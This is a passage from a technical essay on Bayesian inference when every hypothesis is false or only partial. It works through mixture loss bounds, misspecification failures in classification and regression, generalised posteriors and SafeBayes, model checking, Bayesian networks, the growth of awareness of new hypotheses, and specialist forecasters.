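Bayesians can still prove something useful about a misspecified set. A Bayesian who wants to predict the next observation averages the forecasts of the hypotheses, weighted by their current posteriors. Multiplying these forecasts together over a whole sequence $x$ gives the probability that the Bayesian assigned to the sequence, which is also the prior-weighted average

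$$M(x) = \sum_k P(H_k)\, P(x \mid H_k)$$

$M$ is called the mixture. All the terms in the sum are at least zero, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

$$M(x) \ge P(H_j)\, P(x \mid H_j)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

$$-\ln M(x) \;\le\; -\ln P(x \mid H_j) + \ln \frac{1}{P(H_j)}$$

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and the first term on the right is the total log loss of $H_j$. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the logarithm of 1 over that hypothesis's prior. The machine learning paper *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the same derivation and calls the result a fundamental property of Bayesian mixtures.

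The derivation doesn't require a true hypothesis, independent observations or even random data. The inequality would hold even if an opponent who knew the Bayesian's prior chose the sequence. The bound on the extra loss also doesn't grow with the number of observations. If a hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 13.8 nats. That is less than 0.014 nats per observation after 1,000 observations, and the bound per observation keeps shrinking as more arrive.

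For the 60% coin, these are the total losses after 60 heads in 100 tosses:

| Forecaster | Total log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% hypothesis | 69.3 |
| 80% hypothesis | 77.8 |
| Bayesian mixture of the two | 70.0 |
| 60% hypothesis (not on the list) | 67.3 |

The mixture loses 0.7 nats more than the 50% hypothesis, almost exactly the maximum of $\ln 2$. This bound is probably the best answer a Bayesian can give to Ngo. He wants a set of models with low combined loss, and a Bayesian mixture's total log loss is nearly as low as its best member's, however false the members are and whatever the posteriors mean.

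However, the guarantee compares the mixture only with the hypotheses on the list. If they are all bad, the mixture can be equally bad. In the coin example, the mixture settles on the 50% hypothesis and keeps losing about 0.020 nats per toss more than necessary. Fixed weights of two-thirds and one-third would have forecast 60% on every toss, but Bayes' rule doesn't keep the weights at those values.

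The guarantee is also useless for a hypothesis with a prior of zero. This matters when there are too many hypotheses for each to have a positive prior, such as one for every value of a continuous quantity. Statisticians can often solve this by comparing the mixture with a small neighbourhood of hypotheses, but this doesn't work for every set. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, reports misspecified cases in which some predictor does as well as the best hypothesis in the long run, while a Bayesian mixture with any prior does worse by a large constant amount per observation.

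Finally, the guarantee applies only to log loss. People often want something else from a model, such as a correct diagnosis or a small average error, and a low log loss does not ensure either.

### Classifiers that win by luck

Grünwald and Langford proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the difference can be large and permanent. They studied classification, in which a program guesses a yes-or-no label from an example's features, as a spam filter does with an email. They constructed an infinite list of classifiers, each of which uses the value of a different feature as its guess.

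The first classifier is wrong on 20% of examples. All the others, the bad classifiers, are wrong more often. In one version of the construction, 40% of the examples are easy, and every bad classifier gets them right. The other 60% are hard, and each bad classifier is equally likely to get them right or wrong, independently of the rest. Each bad classifier is therefore wrong on 30% of all examples.

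A classifier doesn't supply likelihoods, so Grünwald and Langford converted each one into a set of probabilistic hypotheses by assuming that it errs at the same rate on every example, with a prior over the possible rates. None of these hypotheses is exactly true, because the features that a classifier ignores also carry information about the label. The prior over the classifiers falls slowly down the list, with classifier number $k$ getting very roughly $1/k$. The good classifier's prior can be arbitrarily close to 1.

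After 1,000 examples, the good classifier has made about 200 mistakes and gives the observed labels a probability of about $2^{-722}$. About 600 of the examples were hard, so any particular bad classifier has only a $2^{-600}$ chance of having been right every time. But the list is infinite, and one of the first $2^{600}$ or so classifiers probably has a perfect record. Its prior is about $2^{-600}$ and its likelihood is close to 1. Its prior times its likelihood is therefore roughly $2^{122}$ times as large as the good classifier's, so Bayes' rule strongly favours it.

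On new examples, the lucky classifier is wrong 30% of the time, like all the other bad ones. It soon loses its lead, but by then another bad one has a perfect record, so the good classifier never becomes the most probable, however much data comes in. The largest gap that Grünwald and Langford prove occurs when the best possible error rate is 20%, and the Bayesian's error rate can then come arbitrarily close to 36%. With a small change to the hard examples, the same is true of a Bayesian who averages over all the classifiers instead of using the most probable one.

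This does not contradict the guarantee about log loss. Grünwald and Langford use that guarantee to limit how bad the Bayesian's guesses can be. Each time the mixture guesses wrongly, it has given the actual label a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least 1 bit. Its total loss can't be much more than the good classifier's, which is 722 bits per 1,000 examples, so it can make at most about 722 mistakes per 1,000. Tossing a coin would produce about 500, so the guarantee is no help here. It is more useful when the best classifier is very accurate. If that classifier's error rate is 1%, the Bayesian's long-run error rate is at most about 8%.

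Another rule avoids the failure while using the same prior and the same data. It chooses the classifier $c$ with the smallest value of

$$\text{error rate on the } m \text{ examples so far} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln (1/P(c)) + \ln m}{2m}}$$

If the good classifier has a prior of 1/2, its score after 1,000 examples is about 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, while the lucky classifier's score is about 0 + 0.46 = 0.46. Grünwald and Langford prove that with enough data this rule always gets as close as one likes to the best error rate on the list. So the data contained enough information to find a good classifier, but Bayes' rule didn't find one.

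Bayesians could object that Bayes' rule wasn't designed for sets without a true hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford reply that people use it on such sets all the time, because they rarely know how the noise in their data arises. They concede that Bayesians seldom convert yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities the way the proof does. With decision trees, for example, Bayesians usually allow a different error rate in each branch, which avoids the misspecification but requires a much larger set of hypotheses. The proof also requires an infinite list of classifiers, because with a finite list Bayes' rule would eventually favor the good one.

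### Points with no noise

Grünwald and van Ommen found a similar failure in linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. They simulated data in which a quantity $Y$ depends on the first four of 50 possible predictors:

$$Y = 0.1\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3 + X_4) + \text{noise}$$

The Bayesian considered 51 models, which used the first 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 50 predictors. Every model assumed that the noise variance was the same at every data point, which was true in the "correct-model" experiment. In the "wrong-model" experiment, a fair coin decided whether each data point was ordinary, with twice the noise variance of the correct-model experiment, or "easy", with $Y$ and all the predictors exactly zero. The easy points lie exactly on the true line, so one might expect them to help.

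The four-predictor model contained the true line in both experiments, and only its noise assumption was ever wrong. On average over 30 runs, standard Bayesian inference did very well when the noise assumption was true. When it was false, the posterior moved towards models with far too many predictors, and until there were about 100 data points, the average squared error of the predictions was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The posterior was also overconfident, implying much smaller errors than those that occurred.

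Performance eventually recovered. But when Grünwald and van Ommen repeated the experiment with 100 possible predictors instead of 50, recovery took considerably more data, although the extra predictors had made no difference in the experiment where the model was correct. They suspect that performance would never recover with infinitely many predictors, but have not proved this.

Meanwhile, the mixture's total log loss was lower than that of the best single hypothesis for much of the run, which the guarantee allows but does not require. The mixture predicted a very small variance near the easy points, where it was exactly right, and this outweighed its worse predictions elsewhere. No single hypothesis on the list could do the same, because each used one variance everywhere. Any individual hypothesis in this set with a log loss near the minimum also has a squared error near the minimum, but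 this need not hold for a mixture, because it can be very different from all its members.

After about 90 data points in one run, the mixture was so far ahead of the best hypothesis that a Bayesian who believed the model would have given such a lead a probability of less than $e^{-30}$, or about 1 in 10 trillion. Grünwald and van Ommen call this "hypercompression" and treat it as a sign that something is badly wrong with the model or the prior.

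Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they picked the experiment's data to cause trouble, and say that researchers still need to find out how often real data behave this way. Some well-known non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model, including several forms of cross-validation, also did badly on the same data. The failure was smaller when the easy points were close to zero rather than exactly zero. Still, the experiment shows that a false assumption about noise can spoil an estimate that the model could have got right. It also shows that Ngo's criterion is more demanding than it looks, because one set of models had a very low loss by one measure and a high loss by another.

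### Updating with a loss instead of a likelihood

If log loss isn't what a person cares about, one remedy is to update on the loss that they do care about. Let $L(H)$ be the total loss of hypothesis $H$ on the data so far, and suppose we want a new distribution $Q$ over the hypotheses. It should favour hypotheses with a low loss, but it shouldn't move further from the prior than the data justify. One way to balance these aims is to choose the $Q$ that minimises

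$$w \sum_H Q(H)\, L(H) + \sum_H Q(H) \ln \frac{Q(H)}{P(H)}$$

The first sum is the average loss under $Q$. The second is the KL divergence of the prior from $Q$. The positive number $w$, called the learning rate, determines how much the data count against the prior. To find the minimum, define

$$P_w(H) = \frac{P(H)\, e^{-w L(H)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{H} P(H)\, e^{-w L(H)}$$

Combining the two sums under one logarithm turns the quantity to be minimised into

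$$\sum_H Q(H) \ln \frac{Q(H)}{P(H)\, e^{-w L(H)}} = D(Q \,\|\, P_w) - \ln Z$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on $Q$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $Q = P_w$. So the answer is $P_w$, which is the prior times $e^{-wL}$, rescaled to sum to 1. Statisticians call this a generalised posterior.

If the loss is log loss and $w = 1$, the factor $e^{-wL(H)}$ is the likelihood $P(x \mid H)$, and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, presents this as a different justification for ordinary Bayesian updating. A person can use the posterior without believing that any hypothesis is true, provided they agree that log loss is the right measure of fit to the data and KL divergence is the right measure of distance from the prior. Someone who knows that every hypothesis is false can accept this justification more honestly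 than the usual one. But it makes Bayes' rule one choice among many instead of a requirement of rationality.

With log loss and a learning rate $w$ below 1, the data have less influence. In the coin example, $w = 0.5$ reduces the odds for the 50% hypothesis from 4,700 to 1 to about 68 to 1, and $w = 0.1$ reduces them to a little over 2 to 1. The better hypothesis stays ahead in both cases. But when there are many hypotheses, the learning rate can change which one wins. In the classification example, $w = 0.5$ halves the penalty for the good classifier's mistakes from 722 bits to 361. The lucky classifier made no mistakes, so its penalty is still the 600 bits from its prior of $2^{-600}$. The penalty for the partly lucky classifiers is at least 410 bits, so the good classifier now wins.

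Replacing log loss altogether changes what the reasoner learns about. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single outcome to which a hypothesis gave nearly zero probability can outweigh hundreds of good predictions. Jewson surveys losses that limit the influence of such outliers, and others that count misclassifications directly. When the model is false, different hypotheses are usually best under different losses, even on the same data. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of error matters, as Vassend's engineer did when choosing how to rank lines.

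### Disagreement over the learning rate

The derivation does not determine $w$. For losses other than log loss, the scale of the loss is arbitrary. If a forecaster measures rainfall errors in centimetres instead of metres, every squared error becomes 10,000 times as large. The best hypothesis stays the same, but the posterior becomes far more concentrated on it unless the forecaster also changes $w$.

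In the regression experiments, Grünwald and van Ommen also treated $w$ as an unknown and estimated it by standard Bayesian methods, but the estimates were much too high. These methods choose the value that gives the mixture the lowest log loss, and the mixture's log loss was already misleadingly low.

Their own method, SafeBayes, scores each learning rate differently. It goes through the data in order, computing the generalised posterior from the earlier points before predicting each new one. The loss at each point is the average log loss of the individual hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, rather than the log loss of the mixture's forecast. SafeBayes then picks the learning rate with the smallest total loss.

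Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and one assigns the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 while the other assigns it 0.1. The mixture assigns it 0.5, for a loss of 0.69 nats, but the average of the two separate losses is 1.20 nats. SafeBayes uses the average, so it penalises a posterior spread over hypotheses that disagree. Such a spread is how the mixture achieved its low log loss in the regression experiment. If the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that make the same predictions, the two scores are equal.

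In the wrong-model experiments, SafeBayes chose learning rates well below 1 and predicted far better than standard Bayesian inference. It needed about twice as many data points as in the correct-model experiment to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half the points are uninformative. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard inference in the main experiment. The best theorem about SafeBayes is more limited than these results because it assumes a fixed upper bound on the ratio of the probabilities that any two hypotheses give the same outcome. Ordinary regression models don't satisfy this assumption.

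Other statisticians choose $w$ to make the posterior's intervals the right width. If an ordinary model is correct and there is plenty of data, a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. If the model is wrong, the posterior still narrows around the value with the smallest KL divergence, but its intervals may contain that value much less often. Jewson's review includes several methods for correcting this. One compares the posterior with the results of repeatedly reweighting the data at random, and others aim directly for the correct coverage. *Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (Luo, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) matches the spread of the generalised posterior to that of a second posterior, calculated without assuming a particular form for the data's distribution.

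These methods can disagree because some aim for good predictions and others for intervals of the right width. When a model has several unknown quantities, there may be no single $w$ that gives the right width for all of them. Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving, and warns that using a general loss does not guarantee that the resulting uncertainty is meaningful. A generalised posterior of 0.9 is therefore even harder to interpret as a credence than an ordinary posterior of 0.9 from a false model.

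Generalised posteriors come fairly close to Ngo's idea of judging models by their loss. However, they still divide a total probability of 1 among competing hypotheses and require a loss for each hypothesis on the same data, so they deal with false hypotheses but not partial ones.

### Checking the whole list

A statistician can't learn from Bayes' rule or a generalised posterior that every hypothesis on the list is bad, because both only compare the hypotheses with one another. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that statisticians must therefore also check their models by means other than Bayes' rule. They distinguish the scientist from the "Bayesian agent", an imaginary reasoner, often approximated in software, that is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The scientist knows they may all be false and shouldn't leave all the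 judgment to the agent.

Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many new data sets, and looks for differences between the simulated and real data. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the Bayesian with two hypotheses about the coin is almost certain that it is fair. Simulated runs of 100 fair tosses contain at least 60 heads about 3% of the time, which is a little suspicious. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the odds for the 50% hypothesis over the 80% hypothesis exceed $10^{36}$ to 1, but fewer than one in a billion simulated runs would contain at least that many heads. The check therefore reveals a problem with the model even as the posterior probability of the 50% hypothesis approaches 1.

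Gelman and Shalizi give an example from research by Gelman and his colleagues on income and voting in the United States. The first model allowed some states to be more Republican overall, but assumed that richer people were more likely to vote Republican by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. The researchers then let the effect of income vary by state, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, this model failed too, especially for separate ethnic groups, so they expanded it again. They used Bayesian methods to fit each model, but never calculated the probability that any of them was true.

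A statistician can do such a check without an alternative hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when Mercury's orbit and several other anomalies showed that Newtonian physics needed to change before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Bayes' rule can't represent this situation well, because a theory can lose probability only if some other theory gains it. The catch-all doesn't help, because it doesn't give the anomalies a likelihood.

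A strict Bayesian might answer that a check is an informal way of noticing that the list of hypotheses was too short. This seems right, but standard Bayesian theory has no rule for lengthening the list. In the coin example, someone who sees the model fail the check can add a 60% hypothesis and start again, but they have to think of it themselves. Checks also depend on judgment. A model can pass one test and fail another, and statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are sensitive enough to find serious errors. With enough data, practically any model will fail some test, so Gelman and Shalizi use the checks to find out how a model fails and whether the failure matters for the question being studied.

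## Partial hypotheses and why they do not share a single prior

Unlike the hypotheses about the coin, partial hypotheses don't give a probability to every outcome. Ngo argues that a reasoner can't have a prior over them because several can be true at once. He is right that a total probability of 1 can't be divided among overlapping hypotheses. But this is a smaller problem for Bayesians than the hypotheses nobody has thought of yet.

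### Three kinds of partial hypothesis

Suppose a forecaster cares only about whether tomorrow will be wet or dry, and windy or calm. There are four possible worlds, and a full hypothesis gives each one a probability, such as 0.4 for wet and windy, 0.3 for wet and calm, 0.1 for dry and windy, and 0.2 for dry and calm. A partial hypothesis can leave some of this open in at least three ways:

- A proposition can be true in several possible worlds. "Tomorrow will be wet" is true in two of the four.
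- A rule can predict only some observations. "After the barometer falls, there is an 80% chance of rain the next day" gives no forecast after the barometer rises, and never gives one for wind.
- A constraint can narrow down the probabilities without fixing them. "Rain and wind are independent" allows any chance of rain and any chance of wind, as long as the chance of both is the product of the two.

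Mathematically, a proposition is a set of worlds, a rule is a function that returns a forecast in some situations and nothing in others, and a constraint is a set of probability distributions. We can rewrite propositions and rules as constraints. "Tomorrow will be wet" becomes the set of distributions that give rain a probability of 1, and the barometer rule becomes the set that give rain a probability of 0.8 after the barometer falls. Some constraints can't be rewritten as propositions or rules, since the independence constraint gives no forecast of rain or wind for any particular day.

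A credence is easiest to understand when it is in a proposition, such as "tomorrow will be wet", which is false if tomorrow is dry. But one dry day after a falling barometer doesn't make the barometer rule false, and it is unclear what would. The forecaster could treat the rule as the proposition that the real physical chance is 80%, which is either true or false. If they think 80% is only roughly right, though, they again have to explain what a credence in a known falsehood means. They can still measure the rule's loss on the days when it makes a forecast.

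Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, was the reader who pointed out that the conservation of energy doesn't determine the half-life of tritium. The law is a proposition in this sense. It is true in possible worlds where half of a sample of tritium decays in 12 years, as in ours, and in others where this takes 12 minutes. It leaves most questions about the atoms open, but it does require the particles emitted in the decay to share a fixed total energy. This requirement led Wolfgang Pauli to propose an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, in 1930, because the electrons from decays of this type seemed to carry away too little energy.

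### Credences that sum to 2.4

Suppose the gardener's seedlings are doing badly. The gardener has a credence of 0.9 that the soil is acidic, 0.8 that there are slugs, and 0.7 that the plot floods. The three credences sum to 2.4, but they are perfectly coherent. If the gardener also thinks that the three hypotheses are independent, the credences in the eight possible combinations are:

| Acidic | Slugs | Floods | Credence |
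|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.504 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.216 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.126 |
| yes | no | no | 0.054 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.056 |
| no | yes | no | 0.024 |
| no | no | yes | 0.014 |
| no | no | no | 0.006 |

These eight numbers sum to 1. The four rows with acidic soil sum to 0.9, and the rows for the other two hypotheses sum to 0.8 and 0.7. These three sums add up to 2.4, which is how many of the three hypotheses the gardener should expect to be true, on average.

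If the gardener divided each credence by 2.4 to make them sum to 1, they would become 0.375, 0.333 and 0.292. The gardener would then think the soil probably isn't acidic, despite starting out 90% sure that it is. Finding a slug would also reduce the other two credences to 0, because Bayes' rule would treat the three hypotheses as rivals.

So Ngo is right that there is no prior over the list, if a prior means a set of shares that sum to 1. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, only the credences in the possibilities have to sum to 1, and the possibilities here are the eight rows. The five claims that define Bayesianism in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* don't mention rival hypotheses either. Credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in compatible propositions satisfy the probability axioms, so the overlap doesn't count against Bayesianism as Ngo defines it.

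However, the three credences alone don't determine the table. Pollock (2007) points out in *Probable Probabilities* that if two propositions have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the axioms imply only that the probability of both is between 0.3 and 0.6. In the gardener's case, the probability that all three hypotheses are true could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. If the gardener then learns that the plot floods, the credence in slugs could fall from 0.8 to as low as 0.71 or rise to as high as 1, depending on how often the two go together, which the separate credences don't specify.

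### The cost of a joint distribution

Bayesians reply by starting from the table, which statisticians call a joint distribution. The credence in each partial hypothesis is then a sum of cells, and Bayes' rule applies to the cells as usual. But the table grows quickly, from 8 cells for three yes-or-no hypotheses to $2^{30}$, or over a billion, for thirty. Pollock calculates that 300 would need about $10^{90}$, whereas estimates of the number of elementary particles in the universe range from $10^{80}$ to $10^{85}$.

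Bayesian networks make this much cheaper when most hypotheses have little to do with one another. A network is a diagram with an arrow into each hypothesis from those that directly affect it, which are called its parents. The arrows may not form a loop. Instead of a probability for every cell, the network stores the probability of each hypothesis for each combination of its parents, and calculates a cell by multiplying:

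$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

Suppose a wet autumn makes both flooding and slugs more likely. The gardener has a credence of 0.6 that the autumn was wet. The plot floods with probability 0.9 after a wet autumn and 0.4 after a dry one, and there are slugs with probability 0.9 after a wet autumn and 0.65 after a dry one. This gives the same overall credences as before, 0.7 in flooding and 0.8 in slugs. The probability of both is

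$$0.6 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.59$$

so learning that the plot floods raises the credence in slugs to 0.59 / 0.7, or about 0.84. With a separate probability for acidic soil, the network needs six numbers. A table for the same four hypotheses needs 15, since its 16 cells must sum to 1. For thirty hypotheses with at most three parents each, a network needs no more than 240 numbers.

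In exchange, the gardener has to assume that once you know whether a hypothesis's parents are true, learning about anything other than its effects doesn't change its probability. Here, if you know whether the autumn was wet, learning whether the plot floods tells you nothing more about slugs. That is false if standing water drowns slugs, and flooding might then be evidence against them. The gardener could add an arrow from flooding to slugs, but each extra parent doubles the number of probabilities for that hypothesis. If arrows connect every pair of hypotheses, the network needs as many probabilities as the table.

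People often assume two facts are independent because they can't think of a connection between them. Pollock imagines a car that has a 30% chance of a defective door lock if it has power locks and comes from a particular factory, and a 1% chance otherwise. 33% of all the cars come from that factory, and 85% have power locks. If these two facts are independent, 28% of the cars have both, and about 9% have a defective lock. Without the assumption, the defect rate could be from about 6% to 11%. Pollock thinks it is reasonable to assume independence until there is evidence against it, and offers a theory of probability to justify this.

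Pollock also doubts that networks solve the whole problem. In one of his puzzles, a robot arm tries to lift 300 blocks off a table, half of which are greasy and hard to grip. In principle, the chance of lifting a block could depend on which of the others are still there, so there are more than $2^{300}$ separate probabilities, and Pollock says that a network would have to store them all. This seems too pessimistic. Most people solve the puzzle quickly, presumably because they assume that the other blocks make no difference, and a network built on that assumption would be small. But someone has to judge that the other blocks are irrelevant before building the smaller network.

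The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people can't reason with degrees of belief because they would have to store too many probabilities. To be ready for any combination of ten pieces of evidence, he said, you would need over a thousand probabilities for each proposition you might want to update. Staffel (2013) replies in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?* that you can work out a probability when you need it instead of storing it in advance. Someone watching a Formula 1 race might have a credence of 0.8 that the driver in second place will finish second. When they hear that he has to slow down to save fuel, their credence drops to 0.05. They had probably never considered this possibility, but they know enough about racing to judge how it affects his chances.

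This is a good answer to Harman, but it doesn't show that the spectator had a joint distribution. If someone produces credences one at a time, they may not all fit into a single one. Staffel accepts that people can't reason in the ideal way and often use shortcuts. So Ngo's description of a reasoner with many partial hypotheses and a separate credence in each may be accurate about people. Bayesians can still say that such a person's credences ought to fit together, but the person doesn't have to start from a prior over complete descriptions of the world.

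### Likelihoods for unknown alternatives

A joint distribution covers only combinations of the hypotheses that somebody has listed. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.9 in a theory $H$ and gives the remaining 0.1 to the catch-all. An experiment has a result $E$ to which $H$ gave a probability of 0.2. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + P(E \mid \neg H) \times 0.1}$$

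The posterior for $H$ is 0.95 if $P(E \mid \neg H)$ is 0.1 and 0.67 if it is 0.9. The result supports $H$ when $P(E \mid \neg H)$ is below 0.2 and counts against it when it is above, so without this number the scientist can't tell whether to become more or less confident in $H$. Calculating it requires averaging the probability of $E$ over all the alternatives to $H$, weighted by how probable each would be if $H$ were false, and nobody has listed those alternatives.

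Sometimes one can measure this average without listing the alternatives. *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* (Romanovskiy 2022), a thesis on how Bayesians should deal with new hypotheses, takes an example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush. If $H$ is that Mary is pregnant and $E$ is a positive test, then $P(E \mid \neg H)$ is the test's false positive rate, which a manufacturer can measure by testing people who aren't pregnant. But if $H$ is the Standard Model of particle physics and $E$ is a rare particle decay at the Large Hadron Collider, nobody can collect a sample of universes in which the Standard Model is false. One could instead use the average likelihood of the known theories, an idea that Michael Strevens raises but quickly dismisses. Romanovskiy objects that a new theory can differ sharply from its predecessors. Special relativity, unlike earlier theories, made it certain that light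 has the same speed for all observers moving at constant velocity.

Choosing a prior for the catch-all is also hard. Scientists often judge a theory's initial plausibility by features such as its simplicity and scope, which they can't assess until they know what the theory is. Patrick Maher suggests we can still have opinions about future theories, identified by the order in which they will be proposed. For instance, you might prefer to bet that the next theory in a field will be false rather than true. Romanovskiy doubts that anyone has such an opinion about the seventh theory from now, and says a person could reasonably refuse every bet on it. He accepts that the history of science supports a high credence in the catch-all for fundamental physics, where scientists have repeatedly overlooked better theories. He finds no similar guide for a narrower question, such as whether syphilis came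 to Europe from the Americas.

### Becoming aware of a new hypothesis

When someone thinks of a new possibility, philosophers call it "awareness growth". In Romanovskiy's main example, Liudmila is sure that Ruslana will take her to an Indonesian, Surinamese or Italian restaurant, with a credence of 1/3 in each. If a flatmate points out that Indonesian food may be Balinese or Javanese, Liudmila can divide the 1/3 between them, which is known as refinement. If the flatmate mentions a Mexican restaurant, Liudmila's possibilities expand, but she has no credence left for the new one, so it would have to start at 0 and stay there.

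Some Bayesians avoid the problem by supposing that an ideal reasoner starts with a credence in every possible theory. Romanovskiy rejects this because nobody can follow such advice or deserves blame for failing to. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of Bayesian decision theory, likewise thought that people should apply the theory to "small worlds", in which they deliberately consider only a few possibilities. Liudmila's list of restaurants is a small world, so she needs some way to enlarge it.

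The catch-all, which Abner Shimony introduced into Bayesian reasoning, can serve as a reserve. If Liudmila had kept back a credence of 0.1 for restaurants she hadn't thought of, she could now give part of it to the Mexican one. John Earman calls this "shaving off" and has two objections. First, the reserve shrinks. If a field starts with a reserve of 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth gets only about 0.0002. Evidence that favours the tenth theory by several thousand to one could make up for this, but there is no good reason for later theories to need stronger evidence than earlier ones. Second, the old theories keep their credences when a new one arrives, whereas Einstein's special relativity quickly made its competitors less credible.

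Leah Henderson and colleagues propose arranging theories in levels, where general theories generate the more specific ones below them. A scientist can then give credence to a general theory without listing everything it might generate. They acknowledge that this works only if the hierarchy is known and won't change during the investigation, which rules out most scientific revolutions.

Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn keep the catch-all but give it no definite prior or likelihood. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes for salmonella, and all five test positive. Each dish had a 20% chance of testing positive if the restaurant broke the hygiene rules and a 1% chance if it didn't. The likelihoods are therefore $0.2^5$, or 0.00032, and $0.01^5$, or one in 10 billion. With equal priors, the inspector should think it 3.2 million times more likely that the restaurant broke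 the rules than that it didn't.

But 0.00032 is a very low probability for what happened, so the inspector begins to suspect that the testing kit is contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. The inspector goes back and gives this hypothesis the same prior as the others, which makes it 3,125 times as credible as broken rules. If the inspector thought contamination was a thousand times rarer than broken rules, the ratio would be only about 3 to 1.

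Romanovskiy argues that this method answers both of Earman's complaints, because the inspector rescales the old priors each time and a new hypothesis can easily become more probable than the old ones. The reserve can't run out, though partly because nobody has to say how large it is. But the inspector gets only ratios of probabilities, like the gardener who allowed for an unlisted variety of seed. Wesley Salmon thought ratios were enough, because scientists always choose between theories instead of judging one in isolation. Ratios may be enough for choosing which theory to work on, but the inspector also has to decide whether to close the restaurant, and even the most probable hypothesis on a list can be very improbable.

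Richard Bradley analyses the same example without a catch-all and gets definite probabilities. But he says they express only the relative plausibility of the possibilities we are aware of, so the inspector learns no more from them than from the ratios.

Strevens suggests starting again whenever a new hypothesis appears. The reasoner draws up a new list, chooses new priors, and updates on all the evidence collected so far. This always gives an answer, and Romanovskiy treats it as a fallback if nothing smoother works. But it gives the new theory full credit for evidence its inventor may already have known, and many scientists would dispute that credit.

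Reverse Bayesianism is the best-known attempt at something smoother. It requires the ratios among the old credences to stay the same when a new possibility appears. For example, Liudmila could move from 1/3 in each of three restaurants to 1/4 in each of four. This resembles ordinary updating, which also preserves the ratios among the possibilities that survive the evidence. But the food inspector can't always preserve the old ratios. A contaminated kit would explain the positive tests even if the restaurant kept the rules. If the inspector's contamination hypothesis includes the claim that the restaurant kept the rules, the odds change from 3.2 million to 1 that it broke them to over 3,000 to 1 that it didn't.

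A defender could say that the original hypothesis was really that the restaurant kept the rules and the kit was clean, both together, in which case the ratio hasn't changed. This protects the principle, but people often notice such assumptions only after someone questions them. Romanovskiy gives other counterexamples and concludes that Reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but can still be part of a general method for revising credences.

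Philosophers also disagree about whether everyone needs a catch-all. Strevens warns that without one, Liudmila would have to accept a bet that would lose her everything she owns if Ruslana takes her somewhere else. Romanovskiy replies that the offer would make Liudmila think of other restaurants, and she could then refuse. Chloé de Canson argues that nobody should be certain of something that only observation can settle, and Liudmila hasn't observed that there are only three options. Romanovskiy answers that Liudmila is assuming this for now, not claiming to have settled it. That fairly describes a working list, but it also means that a credence of 1/3 holds only under that assumption, much like Sprenger's probabilities within a model.

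Nearly all of these proposals treat the new hypothesis as a rival to the old ones, but a new partial hypothesis is often compatible with them. If the gardener realises that the seeds might have been too old, this divides each of the eight combinations in two, and the credences in acidic soil, slugs and flooding can stay at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The gardener therefore doesn't need to reserve credence for the new hypothesis. This is an advantage of partial hypotheses, though a Bayesian with a joint distribution can share it. The old credences may still need to change. If the gardener was confident about the slugs only because nothing else seemed to explain the missing seedlings, then thinking of old seeds should lower that confidence, even though both hypotheses could be true.

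## Updating hypotheses that are silent about some of the evidence

The gardener can add a hypothesis about old seeds without taking credence from the others, but Bayes' rule still needs a likelihood from every hypothesis for each new piece of evidence. The barometer rule gives a likelihood only on the day after the barometer falls. One way to update such a hypothesis is to score it only when it gives a forecast. Another is to keep every probability distribution consistent with it instead of choosing one.

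### Specialists

In *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), Freund, Schapire and colleagues studied forecasters that may abstain, which they called specialists. One use was sorting news articles into categories such as politics and sport. Most of the around 100,000 words to consider are irrelevant to any given article, so a specialist might forecast only when a particular word appears.

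Each specialist has a weight, and the weights sum to 1. On each round, the combined forecast is the weighted average of the forecasts that specialists actually give. Once the outcome is in, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each specialist that gave a forecast by

$$\frac{\text{the probability that the specialist gave to the outcome}}{\text{the probability that the combined forecast gave to the outcome}}$$

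Specialists that abstain keep their weights. Suppose three specialists each start with a weight of 1/3. One day the barometer rule gives rain a probability of 0.8, a rule about clouds gives it 0.4, and a rule about sea breezes doesn't apply. The combined forecast is 0.6, and it rains.

| Specialist | Weight before | Probability of rain | Multiplier | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.444 |
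| Clouds | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.222 |
| Sea breezes | 0.333 | none | 1 | 0.333 |

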